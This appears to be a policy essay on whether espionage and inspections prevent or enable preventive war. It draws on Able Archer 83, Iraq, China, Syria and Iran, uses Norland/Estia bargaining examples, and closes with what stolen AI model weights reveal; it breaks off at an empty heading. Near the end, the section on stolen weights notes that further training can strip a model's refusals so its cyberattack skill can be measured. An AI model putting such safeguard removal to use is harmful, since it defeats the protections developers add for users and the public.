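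It's unclear how far Moscow made this mistake. An American review board later described a cycle in which anxious leaders asked for more reports and the reports made them more anxious. Miles doubts this account because he thinks RYaN was still a research project. A month before NATO's exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that the central decisions about RYaN had not yet been made. Its final list of 292 indicators dates from 1986. Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, wrote in his memoirs that RYaN was a "burdensome waste of time".

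RYaN also included a computer model, which weighed some 40,000 military, political and economic factors to compare the two sides' strength. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that the model calculated that Soviet power had fallen to 45 percent of American power by 1984. The review board believed that the model was meant to warn when the Soviet Union had become so weak that a "preemptive" attack might be justified. Such an attack would have been preventive, because it would have been a response to declining Soviet strength. Jones and colleagues think the description of the model probably came from Gordievsky, and nobody has shown that Soviet leaders relied on the model's results.

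### What the two spies reported

Able Archer 83 was the 1983 round of an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters staff practiced the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In its script, Soviet forces invaded West Germany and used chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes. Soviet war plans often used exercises to hide preparations for a real attack, so Soviet officers had some reason to wonder whether NATO was doing the same.

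Rainer Rupp, who spied for East Germany while working at NATO headquarters in Brussels, is said to have reported during the exercise that there was no indication that NATO was preparing for war. If he did, and if Moscow believed him, a spy reassured his side about its rival's intentions when a misunderstanding could have been disastrous. But Miles takes the story from Wolf's memoirs and a 2016 article by Gordon Barrass, who had served on Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, and cites no report by Rupp from November 1983.

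Gordievsky told his British handlers that the KGB was increasingly afraid of the West and worried about the Able Archer exercise. In a 1990 book, he added that on 8 or 9 November (he couldn't remember which) he had seen an urgent telegram from Moscow about an alert at American bases. He concluded that Moscow feared the countdown to a first strike might have begun. No copy of the telegram has turned up. The KGB documents he smuggled out confirm that RYaN existed, but none connects it to the exercise.

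| Evidence | When written or told | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| KGB instructions to offices abroad | February 1983 | The KGB was looking for signs of an attack |
| East German defense minister's briefing | September 1983 | He expected the exercise to go much as in earlier years |
| American reports on intercepted Soviet signals | November and December 1983 | Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland were on alert |
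| Czechoslovak military intelligence report | 1984 | Its authors regarded Able Archer as a rehearsal |
| Gordievsky's telegram | Published 1990 | Moscow feared the exercise might hide an attack |
| Rupp's reassurance | Told in later accounts | NATO was not preparing for war |

The documents from Eastern Europe show less alarm than Gordievsky's story, but they have limits too. The Czechoslovak report dates from after the exercise, when everyone knew that no attack had come. Miles also cites an East German paper saying that the nuclear part of the script didn't reflect NATO's view of the world situation. The paper's title names a different exercise, Wintex/Cimex 83, though Miles says the paper covered both.

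A Soviet general staff officer said in 1993 that Soviet officers had also listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear command channels and believed they would recognize an order to fire. If this is right, this monitoring may have reassured them as much as Rupp did. But it could only have revealed an attack that NATO had already ordered, while a spy at headquarters might have noticed the preparations.

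Gordievsky was a genuine source inside the KGB, but Western governments couldn't agree on whether the Soviet fear he reported was real. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, recalled in 1988 that Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid in ways that Americans couldn't let bother them or pretending to be afraid in order to influence American policy. In estimates from May and August 1984, American intelligence analysts judged that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent conflict.

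Reagan was probably less dismissive than McFarlane remembered. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about being attacked that somebody ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. The following June, he read a CIA memorandum listing Soviet preparations for war and called them "really scary". McFarlane still denied that Gordievsky's reports had caused Reagan's turn toward diplomacy. He said Reagan had long planned it for his second term.

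### How dangerous the exercise was

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that advises the White House on intelligence, reviewed the episode in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990). It read hundreds of documents, held more than 75 interviews, and concluded that key Soviet leaders had genuinely feared an American first strike and that the United States "may have inadvertently placed" relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. The board also criticized the 1984 estimates for explaining away evidence that didn't fit.

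The board's best evidence concerns what Soviet forces did. According to Jones and colleagues, Soviet forces moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them, and flew more than 36 intelligence missions. They also stopped nearly all other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat. But the board wrote only that Soviet military leaders "may have been" seriously concerned, and it admitted it couldn't tell how deeply.

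Miles argues that nobody in power considered attacking. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, called an emergency meeting the day after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September. But on 15 November, at its first meeting after Able Archer, it discussed only domestic matters. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said the exercise had never come to the Politburo's attention. The historian Vojtech Mastny, who published an article on Able Archer in 2009, is also sceptical.

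Miles's case is stronger for the political leaders than for the armed forces. He says the alert ended on 9 November, just when the exercise moved to nuclear weapons, and that frightened commanders wouldn't have relaxed then. But the board's dates for the halt in flights suggest that some precautions lasted longer. Many of Miles's witnesses were Soviet officials speaking years later, who may not have wanted to admit that they had panicked, and the KGB's archives are mostly closed. Most likely, some commanders took serious precautions but Soviet leaders did not come close to ordering an attack.

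Whether or not Soviet leaders were frightened, the episode gives little support to the argument that spying prevents attacks. If they weren't, there was no attack for Rupp to prevent. If they were, their fear had grown despite years of spying on NATO. Rupp may have stopped the alert from going further, but no known document shows it.

An American decision in November 1983 suggests that better intelligence could even have made things worse. Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air forces in Europe, learned that Soviet fighter-bombers in East Germany were on alert. His commander asked whether to raise the readiness of American aircraft in response, and Perroots advised waiting because he thought the evidence was too weak.

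In December, another intelligence report said that the Soviet alert had included preparations to use nuclear weapons immediately. Perroots later wrote that if he had known in November what he found out afterwards, "I am uncertain what advice I would have given". If he had recommended an American alert, nervous Soviet officers might have taken it as the start of the attack they were looking for. Knowing why the Soviets were on alert would have helped him more than knowing how large the alert was.

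The advisory board wanted analysts to weigh each explanation by both its probability and the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Soviet fear is propaganda and a 20 percent chance that it is real. If the United States mistakes propaganda for fear, it suffers 10 units of harm, perhaps because it cancels a useful exercise. If it mistakes real fear for propaganda, it suffers 100. The expected harm is then 20 units from ignoring the fear and 8 from respecting it. In this example the most dangerous possibility is that the other side is afraid, so taking it seriously leads to caution instead of an attack.

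The danger in 1983 came partly from things anyone could see. *The Surprising Logic of Transparency*, a 1999 study of international crises by Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord, found that transparency can make a crisis worse by exposing hostile signals and noise. An open society produces plenty of both. Reagan publicly called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and the KGB could count an American blood drive as a warning sign.

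Spying on an AI program can also produce misleading evidence about a government's intentions. A spy who reads an AI company's internal messages will find many statements by people who have no say in whether their country goes to war. A rival may mistake these for the government's views if it believes the company and the government are close. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that a rival may see close ties even where there are few. It cites Chinese military researchers who repeatedly linked Google DeepMind's abilities to the power of the American state when the company's AlphaGo program learned to play the board game Go better than any human.

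### When the truth is no comfort

In January 1984, Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on Reagan's staff, wrote that Soviet leaders were very nervous about a decisive shift in military power five to ten years later, but not overly nervous about an immediate armed confrontation. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, could have told them whether NATO was about to attack that week, but not what a much stronger United States would want in 1990, because nobody in Brussels or Washington knew.

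Fearon traced preventive war to a commitment problem, which the political scientist Robert Powell examined in a 2006 article, *War as a Commitment Problem*. A state that is gaining power can't bind itself not to use that power later, so two states can go to war even if they have no secrets from each other.

In an invented example, Norland and Estia are dividing something worth 100 a year for ten years. A war would give all of it to the winner but destroy a fifth of its value. Norland has a 60 percent chance of winning a war now, but Estia's new AI will reduce that chance to 10 percent a year from now. Both governments know these figures.

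A war now is worth 0.6 × 80 × 10 = 480 to Norland and 320 to Estia. Both would do better with an agreement that gives Norland 55 a year and Estia 45, which over ten years comes to 550 and 450. But after the first year, Norland could expect only 0.1 × 80 = 8 a year from fighting, so Estia can cut Norland's share from 55 to 8 and Norland will have to accept.

If Norland expects this, the agreement is worth 55 in the first year and 72 over the next nine, or 127 in total. Even if Estia handed over the whole 100 in the first year, Norland would get only 172, so it attacks. Spying on every Estian cabinet meeting wouldn't change this, because Norland already knows everything there is to know.

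Real leaders sometimes keep promises they would gain by breaking, so Norland might still decide not to attack if it trusted Estia enough. With these numbers, Norland prefers the agreement to war if it is at least 83 percent sure that Estia will keep its word. The question is whether spying could make Norland that sure.

### Why present aims may not last

Patell and Guest examine the same difficulty for the United States. They suppose that its rivals fear it will gain a large enough advantage from AI to threaten their survival as states. The United States might try to prevent an attack by showing that it wouldn't use the advantage this way, which they call restraint. They find two problems with showing this in advance.

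One obstacle to judging a rival's intentions has been called the power-shift problem. How a state behaves while others can punish it is weak evidence of how it will behave once they can't. A fine that seems enormous today may also seem trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer.

The type-shift problem is that a state's aims may change. Elections and resignations bring in new leaders, and leaders who stay may want more once they can get it. Most models of signaling assume that a state is either restrained or aggressive and stays that way. If its aims can change, even an honest signal may be out of date by the time it matters.

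Public promises do little to solve the power-shift problem. Suppose an aggressive Estia values dominance at 100 and would lose 30 in reputation by breaking a promise. It can promise restraint, wait until it is dominant and then break the promise for a net gain of 70. Estia would keep its promise only if the loss from breaking it were at least 100. Spending money in advance to show good faith is even less convincing, because an aggressive state has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an attack and so will spend as much as the restrained one does.

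Patell and Guest also consider ways to penalize betrayal. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and that country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But there would have to be enough chips there that losing them would outweigh the gains from dominance, and a dominant United States might be able to take them back by force.

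Spying might succeed where these signals fail, because Norland has more reason to believe the private minutes of Estia's cabinet than a speech. This advantage shrinks if Estia suspects that Norland is reading the minutes, since ministers can then say what they want Norland to read. Even if the ministers speak candidly, the minutes record only what they want now, while Norland can still fight back. The minutes can help Norland recognize a false promise, but they can't show who will govern Estia in five years or how dominance will change them.

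### Partial reassurance and useful doubt

Patell and Guest argue, in reply to their own objection, that real rivals won't be certain of the worst. A rival may doubt that AI can make any country dominant, that the United States is on course to become dominant, or that it would abuse its dominance. Each doubt makes an attack less attractive, so American reassurances might only need to lower the rival's fear a little to prevent one. The reassurances also might not have to last forever, because the rival may expect to catch up.

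In the example, Norland can accept the agreement instead of going to war if the chance that Estia will both become dominant and break its word is no more than about 17 percent. The table shows what this limit means for different chances of dominance, assuming that Norland keeps its 60 percent chance of winning if Estia doesn't become dominant.

| Chance that AI makes Estia dominant | Highest chance of a broken promise Norland can accept |
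|---|---|
| 100% | 17% |
| 60% | 28% |
| 30% | 55% |
| 15% | 100% |

If Norland puts the chance of Estian dominance at 30 percent, it can accept an agreement even if it thinks Estia is slightly more likely to cheat than not. If it puts the chance at 15 percent, it can accept an agreement without trusting Estia at all.

Spying can remove this useful doubt. Suppose Norland initially sees a 30 percent chance that Estia will become dominant and a 50 percent chance that a dominant Estia would break its word. The combined chance is 15 percent, so Norland doesn't attack. Its engineers then test a stolen copy of Estia's best model and raise their estimate of the chance of dominance to 60 percent. The combined chance is now 30 percent, and Norland attacks. To prevent the attack, Norland's spies would also have to find evidence that lowers the estimated chance of a broken promise from 50 percent to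 below 28 percent.

The same theft would have prevented an attack if Norland had started at 60 percent and the tests had lowered its estimate to 30. But a stolen model reveals little about a rival's intentions, so if it raises fears about the rival's power, it may not provide enough reassurance about intentions to offset them.

Attempts to reassure a rival can also remove useful doubt. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States tighten oversight of its most secret weapons programs for weapons that come from AI. They admit that a rival might take the new rules as a sign that such weapons were close, but they expect the benefits to outweigh this risk because the rules would be only weak evidence of an advantage large enough to make the United States dominant.

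### Warning of a change of mind

Spies can be more useful if they stay in place and Estia's power grows slowly. Patell and Guest say continuing diplomacy can help with the type-shift problem because it keeps giving a rival new evidence about American aims. Continuing espionage could help in a similar way, since Norland wouldn't need to know now what Estia will want later if it could count on finding out in time to act.

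Suppose everyone agrees that Estia will become dominant, but in two years instead of one. After the first year, Norland still has a 50 percent chance of winning a war. If Estia's leaders intend to break the agreement, they will keep paying Norland 55 a year until they are dominant, so Norland can't tell from their behavior that they plan to cheat. Without spies, Norland gets 110 in the first two years and, if Estia cheats, 64 over the remaining eight. Norland therefore attacks at once if it thinks the chance of cheating is above about 19 percent.

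Now suppose Norland's spies are certain to discover any such plan by the end of the first year. If they find one, Norland goes to war then and expects a total of 55 + 0.5 × 80 × 9 = 415, where the 55 comes from the first year. That is less than the 480 it expects from attacking immediately, but much more than the 174 it would get if it were taken by surprise. Norland can therefore wait at the start as long as it thinks the chance of cheating is below about 52 percent.

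This is a better reason to think that spying on intentions can keep the peace, because the spies don't have to predict what Estia's leaders will want. But the leaders must form a plan, and the spies must find it, while Norland can still win a war. If AI gave Estia dominance within weeks, or if its leaders changed their minds only after Estia was dominant, the warning would come too late. The timing also matters if Norland loses its access. If Estia's security staff catch the spies in the eighth month, Norland stops expecting a warning when its chance of winning a war is already falling.

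## What states knew before preventive strikes and invasions

The United States lost its best view of Iraq's weapons programs when United Nations (UN) inspectors left in December 1998. It invaded a little over four years later, but by then inspectors had been back for almost four months. Their return weakens what looks like the best historical case for the argument that spying makes a preventive attack less likely. In Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025, the attackers were watching closely before they struck. In 1964, the United States watched China prepare its first nuclear test and decided not to attack.

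### Iraq, 1998–2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN sent inspectors to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and its long-range missiles. Charles Duelfer, who was deputy head of the inspectors and later led the American search for Iraq's weapons, writes in *Finding the Truth* that American analysts came to depend on the inspectors' data during the 1990s. The data was more detailed than anything else the analysts had, and they didn't develop sources of their own that could replace it.

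In July 1998, inspectors at Iraqi air force headquarters found a document about the chemical bombs Iraq had used in its war with Iran in the 1980s. Iraqi officials took it from the chief inspector. It showed that Iraq had dropped about 6,500 fewer bombs than it had declared, leaving the rest unaccounted for. Cooperation collapsed over the following months. The inspectors left in December, American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days, and Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years.

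American agencies now had to rely on satellite pictures, intercepted messages and defectors, some of whom came through an exile group that wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), in conclusions reprinted by OnTheIssues, criticized the agencies for waiting too long to increase their own spying. It also found that they often had no direct access to the defectors they relied on, which made it very hard to judge whether the defectors were telling the truth.

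In October 2002, US intelligence agencies wrote in an official estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports that the Senate Intelligence Committee found these judgments were either overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence. The analysts seem to have believed what they wrote. They knew that Iraq had once had such weapons and had lied about them, and they had no good evidence that the weapons were gone.

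The Carnegie Endowment expected the full record to show two periods in the American assessments, one before 2002 and one from 2002 until the war. The inspectors had been away for three years when the second period began. By then the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made American leaders less willing to accept risks, and they were considering a war. The lack of access made an exaggerated estimate possible, but it doesn't explain why the exaggeration grew in 2002.

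The overhead imagery that analysts still had sometimes misled them. After President George W. Bush called Iraq part of an "axis of evil" in January 2002, the Iraqi army moved its most valuable equipment more often to protect it from cruise missiles. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, later told American interrogators that the officials in charge had never thought this would look suspicious. But an analyst who already believed Iraq had hidden weapons could easily take the trucks as a sign that it was hiding them, so American threats were producing some of the evidence that seemed to justify them.

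After the invasion, Duelfer's Iraq Survey Group searched the country, questioned Saddam and his ministers, and found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of the group's 2004 report, Iraq had essentially lost its capability to produce them in 1991. Saddam wanted the UN to believe this so that it would lift economic sanctions. But he also thought chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s, and he didn't want Iran to find out that he had none left. If inspectors had cleared him completely, they would have reassured the United States but also revealed his weakness to Iran.

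A spy in Saddam's government might not have settled whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Saddam surprised his generals in December 2002 by telling them that Iraq had none. Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the minister who ran the arms industry, had no evidence of any secret program. But that autumn he began to wonder whether Saddam had hidden something, because he couldn't see why Bush would threaten Iraq so bluntly without irrefutable information. If the CIA had recruited Huwaysh, he could honestly have reported that there might be weapons.

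Under the threat of war, Iraq let the inspectors return on 27 November 2002. By 18 March 2003, the team led by Hans Blix had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which had never been inspected before. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear inspections. Its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council on 7 March that his staff had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons program. Blix said he needed some more months. The invasion began on 20 March.

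The inspections didn't stop the 2003 invasion of Iraq, partly because finding nothing proves little to someone who thinks the weapons are well hidden. If an official was 90 percent sure that Iraq had weapons, and thought the inspectors had only a one in five chance of finding them if they existed, he should still have been 88 percent sure after the inspectors found nothing. If he had given them a nine in ten chance, his confidence should have fallen to 47 percent. American leaders had grown confident during the years without inspections, and a few months of searching wasn't enough to change their minds. They also had an army waiting in Kuwait, which they couldn't easily keep there for months.

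Even a perfect search might not have prevented the invasion of Iraq. When Duelfer's report came out in October 2004, Bush defended the war by saying that Saddam might have passed weapons or knowledge to terrorists, and that after 11 September this was "a risk we could not afford to take" (PBS 2004). Bush had an obvious motive to say this, having just learned that there were no stockpiles. But the Iraq Survey Group also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons once the sanctions ended. Complete access to Saddam's thinking would have shown little danger in 2003 and some danger later, and a state may attack to prevent a later danger even when the present one is small.

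If UN inspectors had stayed in Iraq after 1998, they would have had a better chance of preventing the 2003 war than they did when they returned in 2002. American analysts would have kept their best source, and Bush's advisers would have had less room to assume the worst. This supports the argument, but it is a judgment about something that didn't happen.

### China, 1963–64

President Kennedy feared a Chinese nuclear bomb well before China had one. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) describes a huge American effort to spy on the Chinese program. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing the program or sending covert paramilitary teams, and American officials discussed preventive military action with Taiwan.

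In July 1963, Kennedy asked his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese nuclear program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind.

By August 1964, satellite photographs had persuaded American analysts that an installation near Lop Nur, in China's western desert, was a nuclear test site that could be ready within about two months. They still thought a test was unlikely before the end of the year, because they didn't believe China had enough plutonium. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October. It used enriched uranium, which the analysts hadn't expected because they had misjudged what was happening inside China's factories.

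American leaders knew that China's bomb was coming and roughly where China would test it, but they did not attack. A State Department study of October 1963 had argued that a Chinese bomb would change rather little. According to the National Security Archive, the bomb's main military value to China was to deter attacks on Chinese territory. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes the study's view that even long-range missiles would not "eliminate this basic asymmetry" between the two countries. The planners expected the same border wars and revolutionary movements as before. Secretary of State Dean Rusk received the study favorably.

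A second State Department paper, in April 1964, considered an attack directly and concluded that the Chinese program wasn't dangerous enough to justify the political costs and military risks. Even a successful strike would only buy time, and American intelligence might not have found all the important plants. In September, President Johnson and his senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than carry out an unprovoked attack on their own. They left open the possibility of acting with the Soviet Union, but the Soviet ambassador took a Chinese bomb for granted.

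In the threshold example, Norland attacks when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, so if *L* is 20 and *C* is 25, it doesn't attack even when *p* is 1. For the Americans, *p* was close to 1, since China was plainly building a bomb. They held back because their planners had lowered *L*, the harm they expected from a Chinese bomb. The satellites contributed only a little to that estimate. The planners based it mostly on the size of the American arsenal, which was no secret, and on thinking about what China could do with a few bombs.

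More spying might even have made an attack more likely, because a complete map of the Chinese plants would have removed one of the practical objections to bombing them. Without satellites, American leaders might have imagined a larger Chinese program, but they would have had much less idea of where to strike. The decision also depended on who was president, since Kennedy seems to have considered stopping China by force more seriously than Johnson did.

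### Syria, 2007

In mid-2006, Israeli military intelligence suspected that Syria had a secret nuclear program and asked Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, to find out. *The Destruction of Al Kibar* (Oleson, 2019) gives the best-known account of what followed. In early March 2007, Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, was in Vienna for an IAEA meeting. Mossad agents entered the place where he was staying, copied the contents of his computer and installed software to keep monitoring it. The hard drive contained almost three dozen photographs. Ynet's *IAF dropped 17 tons of explosives on Syria reactor in '07* describes them as color pictures taken inside a building in the desert of northeastern Syria, which showed that the building was a reactor for making plutonium.

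Ynetnews gives a somewhat different account, in which two men installed spyware on a Syrian official's laptop and Mossad also obtained blueprints of the reactor and letters to North Korean officials. In both versions, Israel learned from Syria's own files what satellites couldn't show, since the reactor looked like a plain square building from above.

Israel first responded to its suspicion by spying more. It had no plan to bomb the building until it knew what was inside, but it moved quickly after the burglary. The prime minister, Ehud Olmert, set up a secret committee that included three former prime ministers, according to The Algemeiner's *New Details of 2007 Syria Operation May Provide Insight into Iran Attack*. Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* describes a White House meeting in April at which the head of Mossad showed the evidence to Bush's national security adviser. The photographs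 gave Israel a target and a reason to strike soon, because the reactor was almost finished and bombing it once it was running could spread radioactive material.

The American and Israeli governments had the same photographs but made opposite decisions. The CIA agreed that the Syrian building was a reactor. But it hadn't found a plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel, and it had low confidence that the reactor was part of a weapons program. Bush told Olmert he couldn't justify an attack on that basis and proposed diplomacy. Israel bombed the reactor on 6 September. Israel borders Syria, and Olmert thought a Syrian bomb would threaten his country's existence, so he needed less proof about the rest of the program.

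Israel's knowledge of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, also made the attack seem less risky. Israeli officials correctly judged that he probably wouldn't retaliate if he could pretend nothing important had happened, so Israel kept quiet about the raid. It first admitted responsibility in 2018, according to NTI, an American organization that works on nuclear threats.

However, the IAEA told its members in September 2026 that, besides the reactor, Syria's Assad government had concealed a fuel factory, a fuel store and dozens of tonnes of natural uranium metal (Al Majalla, *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets*, 2026). If the Americans had known all this in 2007, they might have been more willing to join the attack.

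Syria is the clearest evidence against the argument that spying makes a preventive attack less likely. Without the photographs, Israel would probably have known only of a suspicious building, and Syria might well have finished its reactor. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state that expects others to see its program doesn't build it, but Syria evidently expected to go undetected.

### Iran, 2025–26

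Few governments have known as much about a rival's nuclear program as Israel and the United States knew about Iran's in June 2025. IAEA inspectors visited Iran's declared plants and reported how much uranium it had enriched. Mossad had stolen a large part of Iran's nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse in 2018, and it had agents inside the country.

According to an IAEA estimate cited in Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent by 13 June 2025. Weapons normally need about 90 percent, and getting there from 60 percent takes little additional work. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports the agency's view that this uranium, if enriched further, could be enough for up to ten bombs.

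The evidence about Iran's intentions was less alarming. In March 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. The head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said in June that his agency had no proof of a systematic effort to make one. Israel claimed to have newer evidence of secret work on weapon parts. It attacked on 13 June, and the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June.

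Spying made these attacks much more effective. Israeli agents had smuggled drones into Iran and used them against air defenses and missile launchers, and Israel killed military commanders and nuclear scientists in their homes. The American preparations had taken longer. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said after the strikes that an officer first saw secret intelligence on Fordow, which is under a mountain, in 2009. The officer and a colleague studied the site for more than 15 years. They realized early that the United States had no bomb that could destroy it and worked with industry to develop one. As with missile silos, a rival's knowledge of the location became more dangerous to the owner as weapons improved.

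Iran says inspectors have helped its enemies too. In June 2025, Iranian media claimed that the IAEA had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists whom Israel later killed. Independent investigators haven't confirmed this. The attackers probably didn't need inspectors to find the main targets, because an Iranian exile group had publicly revealed Natanz in 2002 and Western governments had revealed Fordow in 2009. The IAEA's reports described the equipment and uranium at each plant, which could help someone plan an attack, but the attackers had much better sources for the scientists' addresses and Iran's air defenses.

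The dispute is now over the damaged sites. On 15 November 2026, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, suggested that the IAEA probably wanted to inspect them to measure how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. He gave no evidence for this. But even honest inspectors would have to report any working centrifuges they found at Fordow, and the United States could then decide to bomb the site again.

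The attackers also lost some of what they knew by attacking. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the Israeli strikes began first. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

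Since then, inspectors have seen only the power station at Bushehr. On 18 November 2026, Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reported that Grossi said he could not confirm that Iran's program was peaceful. His agency had lost track of the enriched uranium about 18 months earlier. It had seen no sign of repairs at the damaged plants, but it couldn't rule out that Iran had diverted some of the material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. As with Iraq's missing bombs, a gap in the records is not evidence of a hidden weapon, though a frightened government may treat it as evidence.

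The events after June 2025 support the argument less than they first appear to. The inspectors lost their access, and on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. But the first attack, made with very good intelligence, had caused the loss of access. The opening strikes of the second war killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, so missing uranium was hardly the attackers' only concern. In November 2026, with the uranium still missing, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was no need for military action because economic pressure on Iran was so great.

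### Comparing the four decisions

The last two columns of the table are guesses about what might have happened, and the guess about Syria is the firmest.

| Decision | What leaders knew | What they didn't know | With more access | With less access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003: invasion | Inspectors had found no stockpiles | Whether Iraq had hidden weapons well | War less likely, if inspectors had stayed from 1998 | Probably still war |
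| China, 1964: no attack | The test site was nearly ready | Whether they had found every plant | Attack easier to plan | Probably still no attack |
| Syria, 2007: Israel attacked, the United States declined | The building was a reactor | The rest of the program | The United States perhaps more willing | Probably no attack in 2007 |
| Iran, 2025: Israel and the United States attacked | Main sites, uranium stock, where key people lived | Whether Iran's leaders would order a bomb | Depends on what the leaders intended | Attack harder to carry out |

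Only Iraq gives much support to the claim that a state without access plans for the worst. Even there, the sharpest change in the estimates came three years after the inspectors left, when American leaders already had other reasons to consider war. When Israel had doubts about Syria, it sent burglars to get more information. American officials were more cautious about attacking China because they knew they might have missed some of its plants. A lack of information seems most dangerous when leaders are already inclined to attack and nobody can prove them wrong.

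North Korea is a useful comparison because the United States lost access to its nuclear program and didn't attack. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in 2002 and again in 2009, and tested nuclear bombs in between and afterwards. The United States had good reason to fear the program, but North Korean artillery could do terrible damage to Seoul, the South Korean capital, and North Korea later had nuclear weapons too.

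There is less support for the claim that states use intelligence more for reassurance than for attack. In Syria and Iran, the attackers used good intelligence to choose targets and limit the consequences of attacking. In Iraq, the inspectors' reports reassured several members of the Security Council but not the government that was about to invade.

Part of the reason is that access can only correct exaggerated fears, and Iraq's was the only one of the four programs that was far less dangerous than the potential attacker believed. Syria had a hidden reactor, China was about to test a bomb, and Iran had a large stock of enriched uranium.

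### Attacks that didn't happen

These cases probably make spying look more dangerous than it is. An air strike prompted by intelligence is visible, and people eventually write books about it, but a government that decides against attacking because of intelligence may leave only a few secret memoranda. Suppose 30 governments that would otherwise have attacked decide not to because of what their spies report, and 10 others attack because of it. Historians will hear about all 10 attacks. If they find good records for only one in ten of the governments that held back, they will count 10 attacks that spying helped to cause and 3 that it prevented, when it actually prevented 30.

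The evidence about losing access has the same problem. Governments that lost sight of a rival and did nothing also attract little attention, so the Iraq war may make losing access look more dangerous than it usually is. Four cases are too few to tell which of these errors is larger.

In one fairly well-recorded case, spying reassured a government about a rival's weapons program. In December 2007, American intelligence agencies published their judgment that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons program in 2003. They reportedly relied in part on intercepted communications among Iranian officials, so the spying covered Iran's intentions as well as its facilities. President George W. Bush wrote in his memoirs that the estimate tied his hands on military action, because he couldn't explain attacking a program that his own agencies thought was inactive. He might not have attacked Iran even without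 the estimate, since he had turned down Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Olmert's request to bomb a suspected reactor in Syria a few months earlier.

In June 2025, a reporter reminded President Trump that Gabbard had testified that Iran wasn't building a weapon. Trump said he didn't care what she had said. American bombers attacked Fordow within a week.

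## What a copy of the weights would tell a rival

A rival with a copy of a model's weights can run the model to measure what it can do, much as inspectors who weigh a country's enriched uranium can work out how many bombs it might make. But the rival can learn much less from the weights about what models the other side will have in a year or how it will use them.

### What engineers can measure

Suppose Norland has a copy of Estia's newest model. Norland's engineers would probably test it first on coding, hacking and science, because skill at these could help Estia build better weapons or better AI. They could give the model software with known flaws and count how many it finds. They could also build a replica of Norland's air defense network and let the model attack it. Norland could hardly run that test as a paying customer of the Estian company, because the company might see which network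 Norland was worried about.

With their own copy, the engineers can repeat a test thousands of times. This matters because a model may succeed at a hard task only occasionally. If it breaks into a network in 1 percent of its attempts, a tester who tries ten times will probably see only failures, but an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has a better than 99 percent chance of getting in at least once.

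Developers train most commercial models to refuse dangerous requests, so a customer who asks for help with a cyberattack may learn only that the model refuses. Someone with the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing, then measure how skilled it is at cyberattacks. Further training on Norland's own military data would also show how quickly the model learns a new specialty.

The tests may also hint at the model's purpose. If the model is far better at planning missile strikes than at other kinds of planning, someone in Estia probably trained it for that. Finding no such gap would mean little, because Estia could add the training later or keep a separate military model.

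### What the file leaves out

Norland can estimate from the file how many chips one copy of the model needs, but not how many copies Estia is running. If a copy needs eight chips, Estia could run 50,000 copies in a data center with 400,000 chips. It might use all the copies for AI research, which could let it finish the next model months sooner, or it might use most of them to answer customers' questions.

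While Norland's engineers test the stolen model, Estia may already be training the next one with unpublished methods. Estia's own researchers may not know how good that model will be until they have trained it, so even a spy in the laboratory couldn't tell Norland for certain. Norland also couldn't learn from the weights whether Estia's cabinet planned to use the model to design medicines or to threaten its neighbors.

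### How quickly a copy goes out of date

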